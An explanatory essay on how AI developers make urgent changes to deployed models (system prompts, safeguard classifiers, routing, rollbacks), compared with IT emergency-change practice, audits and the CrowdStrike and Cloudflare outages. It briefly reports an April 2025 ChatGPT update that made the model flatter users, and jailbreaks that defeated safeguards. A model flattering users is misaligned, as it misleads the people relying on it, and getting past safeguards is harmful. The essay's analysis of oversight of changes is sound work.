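# Emergency changes to deployed AI models and the safety review they skip

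## What an emergency change to an AI model is

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their large language models as online services and keep changing them after release. They retrain the model, rewrite its instructions and adjust the filters around it. Most of these changes go through assessment and testing before they reach users. In an emergency change, the developer shortens approval and testing because delay would cause harm, and completes the review after the change is in service.

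Developers typically make an emergency change in response to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. The jailbreak was universal, meaning that one technique worked for many different requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

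A developer that learns of such a hole can ship a fix within hours, after only a few tests. It can run every test first, which may leave the hole open for weeks. Or it can restrict access during testing, which stops the harm but cuts off legitimate users. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists what the company weighs in choosing a response: how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves and across how many questions, what each response would take to build, and how that response would affect legitimate users.

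### What a developer can change

A deployed AI model has several parts, and a developer can apply a fix to almost any of them. The system prompt, the text instructions a developer gives the model before every conversation, is among the quickest to change because the model doesn't need retraining. The developer can also undo the edit by deleting the new line. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage while it prepared a more thorough fix, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

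Changing a system prompt is risky because one instruction applies to every conversation on every subject. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, when the company added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its text short. The model's weights did not change. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, meaning nothing that had worked before the change failed after it. The company ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained, and on one of these evaluations the line lowered performance by 3%.

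A safeguard classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic reported that it could train a new one against a fresh jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but that getting it into production could then take days. The main model stays the same, and a developer can undo the change by restoring the old classifier. The change also blocks more harmless requests. On one set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Correcting this takes much longer than making the change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks spent rewriting a classifier's rules and retraining it, after which the system blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests.

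A system that blocks a request can send it to another model instead of refusing it. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes flagged requests to a less capable Claude model, which answers instead. If that second model is already running, a developer can start or stop redirecting requests about as fast as it can change a setting. Redirection makes it harder for people to know which model they are using. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered them. On one programming benchmark, the rate of fallback to the less capable model was 100%.

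Access restrictions range from blocking single users and capping prompts per hour to prohibiting whole kinds of use and pulling the model from the market (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, *Deployment corrections*, 2023). Some can trigger automatically, which makes them faster than any fix that waits for a person. Some can also be limited to one user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes moving an individual account to stricter blocking or suspending it. Business customers can also attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can penalize one person without restricting the whole application. After a full shutdown, the developer can easily switch the model back on, but by then customers' applications have broken and some customers have left. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries an interruption could lead to deaths. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay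 after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. How narrowly a developer can restrict access also depends on what it knows about its users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic suspended the model for everyone in June 2026 because the company could not check users' nationality in real time.

Changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is the slowest remedy and the hardest to reverse. It requires new training, and because the same weights produce every answer, side effects can appear on any subject. Retraining also may not remove the dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's ratings, steers a model away from dangerous answers but leaves the capability in place. If the new weights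 cause problems, the practical way to undo the change is to restore an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, but the developer then loses whatever else the training improved.

That return to an earlier version is called a rollback. In April 2025 it took OpenAI about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A rollback's large advantage over every other fix is that the older version has already passed its tests and been used by the public. But it helps only when the fault is newer than the restored version. Many jailbreaks also work on older models, and a developer facing one of these might have to withdraw the earlier versions too.

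### Why approval of one configuration does not cover another

Developers run safety tests before they release a model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of twelve companies had published safety policies that set out when or how often evaluations must happen. The test results apply to the specific weights, prompt and any classifiers that were tested together. If a developer changes one of these parts, some of the results no longer apply to the deployed system. A full re-evaluation means rerunning all the safety tests that the model had to pass before release.

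Changing a setting can also affect a model's risks, even when the underlying model stays the same. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 run with more parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

Prompts also affect how safely a model behaves. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting a user's data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tested and deployed its models before GPT-5.6 with extra prompting that helped them avoid such accidents. The test therefore measured the model and the prompt together. An engineer who hurriedly trimmed that prompt to fix an unrelated problem would have removed part of what had been tested.

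A jailbreak test may use fewer safeguards than the deployed system, or stricter ones. OpenAI's main jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 attacks the bare model, without the full set of production safeguards. Its scores don't depend on a classifier, so they remain valid when the classifier changes, but they give no evidence that the new one works. Anthropic had the opposite problem in 2025. An earlier classifier system had held up well against attacks by hundreds of outsiders, but the classifiers the company puts into production are smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Its report warns that there is "no guarantee" of equal robustness.

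The GPT-5.5 jailbreak left a similar gap. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the Institute's finding, but The Decoder reports that a configuration issue in the deployed version prevented the Institute from verifying the final configuration. Outside experts had examined only the vulnerable setup.

Testing a patch on its own can also miss problems that arise only when it is combined with other changes. OpenAI concluded that the changes in its April 2025 update had each looked beneficial but may have made the model flatter users only in combination. Anthropic likewise found that its brevity instruction caused harm together with other prompt changes.

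Not every edit requires every test. After a new classifier is added, earlier test results for the model alone still hold, but those for the model with its safeguards are undermined. New weights undermine nearly all earlier results. After a rollback, the earlier approval applies again only if the prompt, classifiers and routing are also restored.

### Normal, standard and emergency changes

IT departments have long sorted changes by how much checking each receives, and their vocabulary fits AI services well. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance for running IT services, defines a change as any addition, modification or removal that could affect a service, even indirectly (O'Reilly, *Value Streams for New Services*). Adding a sentence to a model's system prompt therefore counts as a change, just as replacing its weights does.

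*Change Enablement*, a guide from the university IT department at Metro State, sets out the three ITIL categories of change. A standard change is routine, low-risk and of a type approved in advance, such as blocking an account that has triggered a known misuse rule. A normal change goes through full assessment, testing and approval before it enters service, and riskier changes are assessed in more depth. Retraining a model would ordinarily be a normal change. An emergency change has to go in as soon as possible, for instance to resolve a major incident, so it takes a shorter approval route. An assessment called the retrospective review follows while the change is in service, after which the developer may keep, amend or remove the change.

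Whether a rapid change is an emergency change depends on whether someone approved that type of change beforehand. OpenAI, for example, keeps its rules on when a model must ask a user for confirmation in the system message, partly so that it can update them rapidly. If someone has already approved such edits within stated limits, a rapid edit is a standard change and needs no further review. If no one has, and the edit is made anyway because waiting would cause harm, it is an emergency change and still needs its review.

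### When patching early pays

An inequality captures the choice between patching now and testing fully first. Let h be the harm per day that the fix prevents, and let T_full and T_min be the days that full and minimal testing take. Patching early stops the harm T_full − T_min days sooner. Against that stands the risk that the quick tests miss a harmful regression that the full tests would have caught. Let Δp be the added chance of such a regression, H the harm it does per day, and D the number of days until someone finds and reverses it. Patching early is worth it if

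h × (T_full − T_min) > Δp × H × D

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day, full testing of a patch takes 14 days and minimal testing takes one. Releasing the patch after minimal testing then prevents 10 × 13 = 130 units of harm. Suppose also that skipping full testing adds a 20% chance of a regression that does 40 units of harm a day. The expected harm is 0.2 × 40 = 8 units for every day the regression would stay in service. If the developer would need 30 days to find and reverse it, the expected harm is 240 units and skipping full testing is a mistake. If the developer would need three days, the expected harm is 24 units and skipping full testing is the right choice. The break-even point is 130 ÷ 8, or about 16 days.

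Whether patching early is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast the later review is. If a regression were reversed in three days, patching early would be better even if the regression were certain, since the loss would be 120 and the gain 130. If the reversal took 30 days, patching early would be better only if the added chance of a regression were below about 11%.

Real values of D vary enough to change the result in the invented example. Anthropic's account of Claude Code covers three faulty changes, which it reversed or fixed after 34, 15 and 4 days. These were not emergency changes, and they hurt the quality of answers rather than safety, so they are a guide only to D. In the invented example, 34 days gives an expected loss of 272, more than twice the gain, while 15 days gives a loss of 120, slightly less than the gain.

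The example also shows why the full tests should start on the day the developer learns of the jailbreak and continue while the patch is in service. They then finish on day 14, when the patch has been live for 13 days, which leaves about three days to reverse a bad patch before it does more harm than good. If the team waits a week to start, the tests finish after that point.

Estimating h is hard, but severity scales help. In a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic first assesses how much the technique lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. If it adds nothing, the scoring stops. In that case h is close to zero, so skipping tests gains little.

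The formula assumes that the patch stops all the misuse. If it stops only half, the gain in the example falls from 130 units to 65, and the balance point falls from 16 days to eight. The formula also assumes that attackers won't adapt, but Anthropic expects some to develop methods that get around its retrained classifiers entirely. If they do so five days after the patch goes in, the gain is 50 units and the balance point is about six days. The formula has no term for false positives, which are certain to harm users every day once a stricter classifier goes live. It also compares only two courses of action, so a developer that could restrict access during testing has to work out separately how much each day of lost service would harm its users.

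Deliberate abuse is harder to quantify. Every quantity in the formula is an estimate, and the people best placed to supply the estimates are often those who want the change released. A team with a late feature can describe it as a fix, overstate the harm of waiting and call the risk of a regression negligible. With those figures, the inequality will favour release.

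## Emergency changes in corporate IT

IT departments usually require someone outside the team to agree that an emergency exists, so that teams can't declare their own. A small group then approves the change, and engineers test what they can in the time available. ITIL describes this procedure in general terms. US bank examiners have their own version, and many organisations publish more detailed rules of their own.

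### The procedure step by step

The *Change Management System Process Guide*, a 2016 manual from Virginia Commonwealth University's Technology Services, requires staff to have a designated approver acknowledge that an emergency exists before they make an emergency change. The manual lists three signs of an emergency: the change would restore service immediately, it would fix an existing problem immediately, or it has to be made immediately and nobody recognised the need early enough to use the regular process. The third sign is hard to reconcile with the manual's rule against using an emergency change to avoid the notice period for a planned one, because a team that forgot to file its request can truthfully say that nobody recognised the need in time. The notice period is twenty business days for the riskiest changes.

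ServiceNow's *Change types*, the documentation for a program that IT departments use to track changes, treats a change as an emergency when the impact on a service is imminent, even if no harm has occurred yet. Under that definition, a jailbreak that a researcher reports privately could justify an emergency change before anyone has abused it.

The change then needs approval. The university's ordinary change advisory board, a group of managers and technical experts, meets on Mondays and Thursdays. In an emergency, a smaller board meets as soon as necessary. The chief information officer and the chief of staff lead it, and its other members depend on the problem. An emergency change with less impact needs only the approver's consent. The requester and the approver decide whether to call the board, so the requester has a say in how many people examine the change.

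Organisations shorten approval in different ways. In ServiceNow's software, an emergency change skips peer review and goes straight to the group that approves changes for the board. This saves time but leaves out the colleagues who are probably best placed to spot a technical mistake. Isambard-SC, the team behind Britain's Isambard supercomputers, asks the same questions as it would for a normal change, but faster. Its emergency board asks what happens if the change fails, how staff will monitor it afterwards, and what other changes are due at the same time. The last question is directly relevant to AI models, as the combined changes in ChatGPT and Claude Code showed.

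The clearest guidance on testing comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of US bank regulators that writes handbooks for examiners. FFIEC's *Emergency Modifications* tells banks to test an emergency change before installing it whenever possible. A bank that can't test thoroughly must at least back up its files and programs and have a procedure ready for removing the change. This guidance comes from an April 2004 booklet. The council replaced it in September 2024, according to OCC's *FFIEC Information Technology Examination Handbook* (2024), a bulletin from one of the regulators.

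The FFIEC rule allows weaker testing if the change is easy to reverse. This is sensible when faults are noticed quickly, as when a payment system stops working. It is less sensible for a language model that has become slightly more willing to help with a dangerous request, because even with a rollback ready, the developer may not learn for weeks that it needs one.

Staff still have to document an emergency change once it is in service. VCU doesn't expect them to enter the change in its tracking system beforehand, but it gives them one business day afterwards to supply the same documentation as for any other change. The Farm Credit Administration, which regulates US agricultural lenders, calls for a form in its *FCA Essential Practices for Information Technology*. The form lists the change, the reason for the emergency, the person who made the change and the date, and includes an authorising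 signature.

The guidance differs most on the retrospective review. At VCU, the full board looks at why the emergency arose and how to prevent another. FFIEC wants management to evaluate the change itself in detail as soon as possible. The Farm Credit Administration goes further and expects the institution to complete its normal procedures after the fact, including acceptance testing and a decision on the security impact. A board could answer VCU's questions without anyone running the tests the team skipped. VCU sets no deadline for finishing the review, although its board meets twice a week.

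An emergency change therefore takes more work than it first appears, since the organisation still has to do most of what a normal change requires. Advisera, a training company, summarises ITIL's advice as keeping emergency changes to an absolute minimum and re-evaluating every one.

### What ITIL 4 changed about approval boards

For a long time, the standard safeguard in IT was a board that approved each significant change. US federal guidance still described it that way in 2017, when the State Department's Office of Inspector General published *Audit of the Department of State's Information Technology Configuration Control Board*. The audit quotes Special Publication 800-128 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes the board as "a check and balance on configuration change activity" whose members represent different parts of the organisation. NIST also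 expects staff to test a proposed change for its effects on security and function, and to present those effects to the board.

ITIL 4, released in 2019, moved away from this model. Each type of change has a designated change authority, which need not be a board. According to Metro State, ITIL 4 encourages organisations to spread out authorisation, for example through peer review or automated testing, so that work keeps moving. A board may still give expert advice on high-impact changes. *The Change Enablement Practice*, an article by the software vendor EasyVista, says that mentions of the board are now hard to find in the ITIL 4 guidance.

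The first ITIL 4 book called the practice "change control", meaning control of the rate of changes. *Continuous Integration/Continuous Deployment (Of Guidance)* (Anand, 2019), written for AXELOS, the company then responsible for ITIL, explains that the name became "change enablement" because readers took the old name to mean controlling teams. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reports that ITIL Version 5 has since launched with the ITIL 4 practice guides unchanged, and that updates to them were due in the second half of 2026.

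Decentralised approval can give teams less reason to declare an emergency. If a normal change needs only a colleague's review and a set of automated tests, it may take only hours. An AI developer could get some of the same benefit by automating more of its safety tests. With decentralised approval, however, fewer people outside the team see each change, so the team may not hear about a conflict that only an outsider knows of.

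### Break-glass access at Google

Requiring approval protects a service only if nobody can change the service without it. A written rule relies on staff to obey it, even under pressure in the middle of the night. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how, as of May 2024, the company enforced its rule with an authorisation check in software. Borg starts and manages programs on Google's servers, where it runs hundreds of thousands of jobs. Google built the check mainly to guard against insider risk, meaning an employee who abuses their access or an attacker who has stolen an employee's credentials.

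The check depends on several earlier steps. At least one engineer other than the author must review and approve most changes to source code. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate recording what went into the program. The certificate includes a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches.

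When an engineer asks Borg to start the program, Borg's central controller checks whether the program meets the policy for that service. The default policy requires code that Google can trace to its source and that engineers have submitted to the official repository, which generally means someone has reviewed it. If the program fails this check, the controller withholds the program's credentials and doesn't start it, even if the engineer has permission to deploy programs. Settings, which in an AI service include the system prompt, go through the same review as code, so an engineer can't start an approved program with unapproved options.

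A check this strict could make an outage worse by blocking the repair. Google therefore provides break-glass access, which it calls "emergency response procedures". This built-in override lets staff skip a technical control in an emergency and records that they did. A developer who sets an emergency flag and submits a justification can run code that nobody has reviewed. The override also works when the authorisation system fails and would otherwise block a deployment.

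The system logs the details of the job, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. VCU requires an approver's consent first, but Google doesn't mention needing a second person's consent before the override takes effect. The main restraint at Google is that other people find out straight away. This is faster and probably discourages casual use, but it won't stop a developer who mistakenly believes a fix is good.

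Google also checks programs after they have started. At least once a day, a process compares running jobs with their current policies and looks for jobs started through the emergency procedure. When it finds a job that breaks its policy, it notifies the service's owners so that they can reduce the risk. The owners should therefore keep getting notices about an unreviewed fix until they replace it with a reviewed version. The notices don't remove the fix, so the owners still have to act.

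### The same check for model weights

An AI developer could build a similar check for its models. Weights are stored in files, and a hash can identify a file exactly. After the release tests, the evaluation team would sign a record containing the results and the hashes of the weights, system prompt, classifiers and routing rules it had tested together. The servers would then run only combinations that had a matching record.

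If an engineer changes one word of the system prompt, its hash no longer matches that of the approved prompt, so the new prompt needs either fresh approval or the break-glass override. A developer that wanted to allow some prompt edits as standard changes could write limits for them into the policy in advance, and edits within those limits would pass without an override.

The override could also be narrow. Engineers responding to a new jailbreak might use it to install a retrained classifier while the servers still required the approved weights and prompt. The log would keep a copy of the new classifier and the reason for it. The system would report the unapproved combination daily until the team finished the retrospective review or withdrew the classifier.

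Whoever approves a change to a model would have to rely on test results, though. A colleague can read a change to source code and form a view of what it does, but nobody can predict how a model will behave by comparing billions of old and new weights. A matching hash would prove only that the model in service is the one the developer tested, not that the tests were any good. Google has a related difficulty with the iterative development of machine learning code, which it considers a poor fit for human review before deployment, and it uses alternative controls there.

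### How often emergency changes fail

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) measured how often technology changes fail at financial firms. It analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019, and supplemented the data with questionnaires and industry workshops (HSF Kramer, *FCA publishes technology change management review*, 2021). According to the FCA's summary, failed changes cause a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and the market.

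According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, incidents followed 1.6% of all changes, 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. The firms studied had 13,767 incidents in total. About 14% of these affected customers, or around 80 per firm, which implies a sample of roughly two dozen firms.

The 1.5% figure counts only incidents, and a defect becomes an incident only when it causes trouble that someone notices, so the figure doesn't show that firms can safely shorten their reviews. An emergency fix that opened a security hole would count as a success if nobody had exploited the hole yet. Skipping tests makes this worse, because tests are one way a firm would have found the hole. The same problem would affect an AI developer that judged its emergency patches by the number of complaints. Users complain when a model refuses harmless requests,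 but people who find that it now answers dangerous ones have no reason to report it.

Many emergency changes may also have been small repairs, such as correcting one setting, while the other changes included large new systems. This difference could distort the comparison. As a hypothetical example, suppose small changes fail 1% of the time after a full review and 1.5% after a shortened one, and large changes fail 4% of the time after a full review. If every emergency change is small, the emergency failure rate is 1.5%. If the other changes are 80% small and 20% large, their failure rate is 1.6% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%). The emergency route then looks slightly safer, although shortening the review has raised the failure rate of small changes by half. To find the effect of the review, the FCA would have had to compare changes of similar size and risk.

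The regulator suggested another explanation, that firms may be more alert to risk when they make an emergency change. This is plausible, since a senior manager may be watching and the engineers may have put other work aside. If so, the 1.5% reflects a short review that people took seriously, and it does not show what would happen with no review. A firm that made emergency changes every day might also lose that extra attention.

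Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), an article on a legal blog, reports that firms with more old and heavily patched technology needed more emergency changes, and that these changes were more likely to fail. Firms that made more emergency changes thus tended to have a higher failure rate, though the old technology could explain both. Even so, the finding suggests that an unusually high number of emergency changes is a sign of problems in the underlying system. In an AI service, the equivalent might be a classifier that needs a new patch every few days.

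A simple failure rate also doesn't account for severity, so a brief fault at one branch counts as much as an outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's in July 2024. For a developer whose patch reaches every user at once, the worst case may matter more than the average one.

Full review may not be rigorous either. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes that firms reported to the FCA, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021). The high approval rate could mean that teams withdrew or repaired weak proposals before the boards saw them, or that the boards approved almost anything. Morgan Lewis reports that firms need to make better use of their boards and review risk more thoroughly, which at least partly supports the second explanation.

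### Reviewers who did not review

In the State Department audit, Kearney & Company, an accounting firm working for the inspector general, examined how such a board handled requests to change the department's computer systems worldwide. A request went through checks for completeness and scope, then to technical reviewers in twenty areas such as privacy and IT security, and finally to a vote. Staff could mark a request as routine, as expedited if it was too urgent for the routine timetable, or as an emergency if it involved unforeseen events that affected the department's systems or networks.

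| Priority | Days allowed in total | Technical reviews that had to be complete |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20 | None of 20 |
| Expedited | 6 | 7 of 20 |
| Emergency | 4 | 7 of 20 |

The "none" in the table results from a feature the department called a "default proceed". If a technical reviewer did not respond to a routine request in time, the software recorded permission to continue on that reviewer's behalf, so a routine request could in theory pass this stage without a single review. On paper, the shortened procedure for urgent requests guaranteed more scrutiny than the full one, because it required seven actual reviews, covering privacy, technical countermeasures, IT security, accessibility for disabled users, network capacity, email, and accreditation and contingency planning.

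Of 54 requests that completed the technical stage, 42 had at least one silent reviewer. The department's update to version 9.0 of Apple's operating system went through with nine silent reviewers. Managers argued that silence meant a reviewer had used the full time and found no reason to object, but several reviewers told the auditors that when they stayed silent, they had done no review.

The final vote added little scrutiny. The auditors traced 35 requests through voting, all of which passed, and concluded that voters had never rejected a request. One voter would not oppose another bureau's request in case that bureau later opposed his. Another voted on requests as soon as they arrived, without reading them. The central records contained no evidence of testing for 49 of 78 requests, although individual bureaus may have tested some locally. The board approved one device before anyone had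 finished testing it on the department's network, and the device caused problems with other products after it was installed.

The auditors recommended abolishing the default proceed. The department refused, saying that a "default stop" would replace it and slow everything down. The inspector general's office replied that if reviewers were already examining every request, recording a decision should take no extra time. Delay was a real problem, though. Routine requests took 50 days on average against a limit of 20, and one technical review finished 896 days late. Some reviewers added to the delay by blocking requests just to gain more time, and one did so with every request he received.

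Delays like these give staff a motive to call ordinary work urgent, but the audit can't show whether they did, because only two of the 78 requests in its sample were expedited or emergency requests. One of the two lacked the required approval of its urgent status, but two cases are far too few to support a rate. The evidence about silent reviewers is much stronger, and it also applies to retrospective reviews. Once a fix is in service and the pressure has gone, reviewers have even less reason to reply promptly. A procedure that treats their silence as consent would close the review without anyone having done it.

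A more recent audit, the Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026), covers the state's main accounting system, FLAIR, and a smaller program that helps prepare the state's financial statements. The auditors looked at program changes in general, not emergency changes specifically. They examined seven of the 79 changes made to FLAIR in the year to June 2025. The code review requirement applied to six of these, and none of the six had records of a review. Managers explained that the developer and the assigned reviewer could decide between themselves that a detailed review was unnecessary.

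The smaller program had no code review process because the only person who knew enough to review the code was the developer who wrote it. An AI company could have the same problem in an emergency, when the few people who understand a classifier well enough to check a patch may be the ones who just wrote it.

The department also never compared the changes that had gone live in the smaller program with those that managers had approved. Managers believed that users would detect any unauthorised code when they reviewed the program after a change. The auditors called this a mistake. Users see what a program produces, and an unauthorised change may not affect anything they look at. The audit does not report an actual unauthorised change, but without the comparison the department had limited means of knowing whether there had been one. A retrospective review has the same weakness if it depends on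 staff to report their own emergency changes. To catch unreported changes, an organisation has to compare what is running with what it approved, as Google's daily check does.

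## Two fast updates that caused outages: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' computers with a routine update. In December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, broke many of those sites for 25 minutes while trying to protect them from a newly disclosed flaw. Both companies normally released new software through a staged rollout, in which a change goes first to a small share of users or machines and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. The changes that caused these outages took a faster route that had no stages.

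### CrowdStrike's threat data

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. CrowdStrike put new versions of the sensor through automated and manual tests, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faster route, called Rapid Response Content, carried only patterns for the sensor to match against activity on the machine, so that CrowdStrike could respond to new attack techniques without releasing a new sensor.

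An automated validator checked each of these files before release. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all customers in one session, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a U.S. House hearing in September 2024. The company sent 10 to 12 such updates a day. According to The Record, Meyers said the company had not treated them as code because they were "strictly configuration information". In ITIL's terms, they were standard changes, so nobody had to declare an emergency to send one.

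The defect dated from February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a template for detecting attacks through named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to pass data to each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the first four pattern files built on the template had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to check the missing input. CrowdStrike's twelve automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field, so they didn't reveal the problem.

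On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of its list, and hit an invalid memory address. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

The validator passed the file because the file matched the template's definition, which also specified 21. Both were wrong about the sensor. Running the new file in a real sensor would probably have exposed the fault immediately, but CrowdStrike did not require that test for each new file. It relied on the validator, a stress test from March and the four earlier successes.

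CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, according to the estimate that committee members cited at the hearing. Neither of the company's post-mortems gives a total.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but the others had already saved it to disk. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in Windows startup so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. Many machines therefore crashed on every restart before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to try a reboot and, if that failed, to start the machine in safe mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. In the inequality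 for patching early, D would have to cover the time until the machines worked again, which was ten days for some, rather than the time until CrowdStrike withdrew the file.

The update also wasn't urgent. CrowdStrike describes it as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and does not mention an attack in progress. A day's delay for a staged rollout would probably have done customers very little harm. Representative Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had already started releasing updates in stages after one of them crashed Windows machines in 2007.

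### Cloudflare's second change

Cloudflare had good reason to act quickly, because researchers had disclosed a critical vulnerability that week in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites. At the time, Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's content in memory to check it for attacks (Cloudflare, 2025). Some websites built with React accept requests of up to 1 megabyte by default, so Cloudflare began raising its limit to match, using its gradual deployment system.

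During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger limit. They didn't need the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off through the company's global configuration system, which sends a setting to every server within seconds.

The tool used a firewall rule whose only purpose was to run a second set of rules on trial. To disable the tool, the engineers turned off this rule with a killswitch that Cloudflare had built for quickly stopping misbehaving rules. They followed the standard procedure, and the killswitch had worked before, but nobody had used it on this kind of rule. The servers skipped the trial rules as intended. However, a bug that had been in the code for years made it fail when it tried to process the missing results, so visitors got an error instead of a web page.

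Cloudflare deployed the setting at 08:47 UTC, and automated alerts led it to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was flowing again at 09:12. The outage affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a particular set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

Most of the 25-minute outage fell between the alert and the reversal. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, says that the company's security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. Some internal systems also depended on others that had failed. Cloudflare had emergency ("break-glass") access, but the plan says it was too slow.

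### How the changes escaped the stages

CrowdStrike exempted a whole category of change because a list of patterns can't do anything by itself, so it seemed safer than a new program. But the sensor could still do something dangerous when it read the list, and nobody had run its code with those particular patterns. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a system prompt, which is only text but can change what a model does.

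Cloudflare put the main change through the proper controls, but a minor change made to support it caused the outage. Engineers under pressure are likely to judge a supporting change by its purpose, and switching off an idle test tool sounds trivial. Suppose an AI developer is installing a new safeguard classifier in stages and finds that a monitoring program can't read its output. Someone may switch off the monitoring everywhere so that the rollout can continue. Even if nothing crashes, the developer would lose some of the evidence it needs for the retrospective review.

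Both update routes had good records, and both failed the first time someone used them in a new way. CrowdStrike had never before put a specific pattern in the 21st field, and Cloudflare had never used the killswitch on that type of rule. A long run of successes is therefore weak evidence that a change is safe if it does something earlier changes didn't, even if it is officially in the same category.

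### What a staged rollout can catch

A staged rollout limits how many people a bad change reaches before someone notices. If CrowdStrike's first stage had included 1% of the machines that crashed and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. It very likely would have stopped, since crashes are easy to detect. Cloudflare's alerts went off within three minutes.

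Faults in an AI safeguard can be much harder to notice. In an invented example, a service with 10 million conversations a day runs a new classifier on 1% of them, or 100,000, for one day. If the classifier doubles the share of harmless requests it blocks from 1% to 2%, false positives in that group rise from 1,000 to 2,000, which the developer could hardly miss. If it also doubles the rate of dangerous answers, the expected number in that group rises from one to two. But even with the old classifier, a group that size would have two or more by chance on about 26% of days. Someone would also have to recognise the answers as dangerous.

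A staged rollout can protect users from crashes and heavy overblocking, but it's a poor test of whether a safeguard has become weaker. To measure that, the developer has to send the new system dangerous requests and count how many get through.

Staging also leaves everyone outside the first group unprotected for longer, and a determined attacker could keep opening accounts until they got one with the old safeguard. The extra harm is usually modest, though. In the earlier invented example, spreading the patch over one extra day would allow at most 10 of the 130 units of harm that patching early prevented.

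### Is a safeguard classifier like CrowdStrike's threat data?

Both are small components that the company updates often to keep up with attackers, and both can change without a new release of the main product. The company may therefore be tempted to give classifiers their own permanent fast route for updates.

CrowdStrike, however, shipped its own machine-learning models with new versions of the sensor, which it released in stages by a slower route. The fast route carried patterns that people had written. A validator could in principle have checked the format of those patterns completely, but a format check cannot show that a retrained classifier makes good decisions.

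A closer parallel is an earlier Cloudflare outage, on 18 November 2025, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes. It began with an automatic update to the classifier Cloudflare uses to identify bots. The update spread to the whole network at once, and the servers could not read the new data. A retrained AI safeguard could fail the same way, and a staged rollout would catch such a failure quickly.

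Recovery would usually be easier for an AI developer than it was for CrowdStrike. A hosted model's classifier runs on the developer's servers, so engineers can restore the old version without visiting millions of machines. But they can't take back dangerous answers that users have already received.

The right behaviour after a failure also differs. Cloudflare now wants its servers to keep the last working configuration when they can't read a new one, and to let traffic through if they have no working configuration. This is sensible for a bot detector, because an hour of unwanted bots is better than an hour without websites. But if a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons let everything through, the safeguard would be gone. Keeping the old version is safer, but in an emergency it may be the version the jailbreak defeats.

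### What the companies changed

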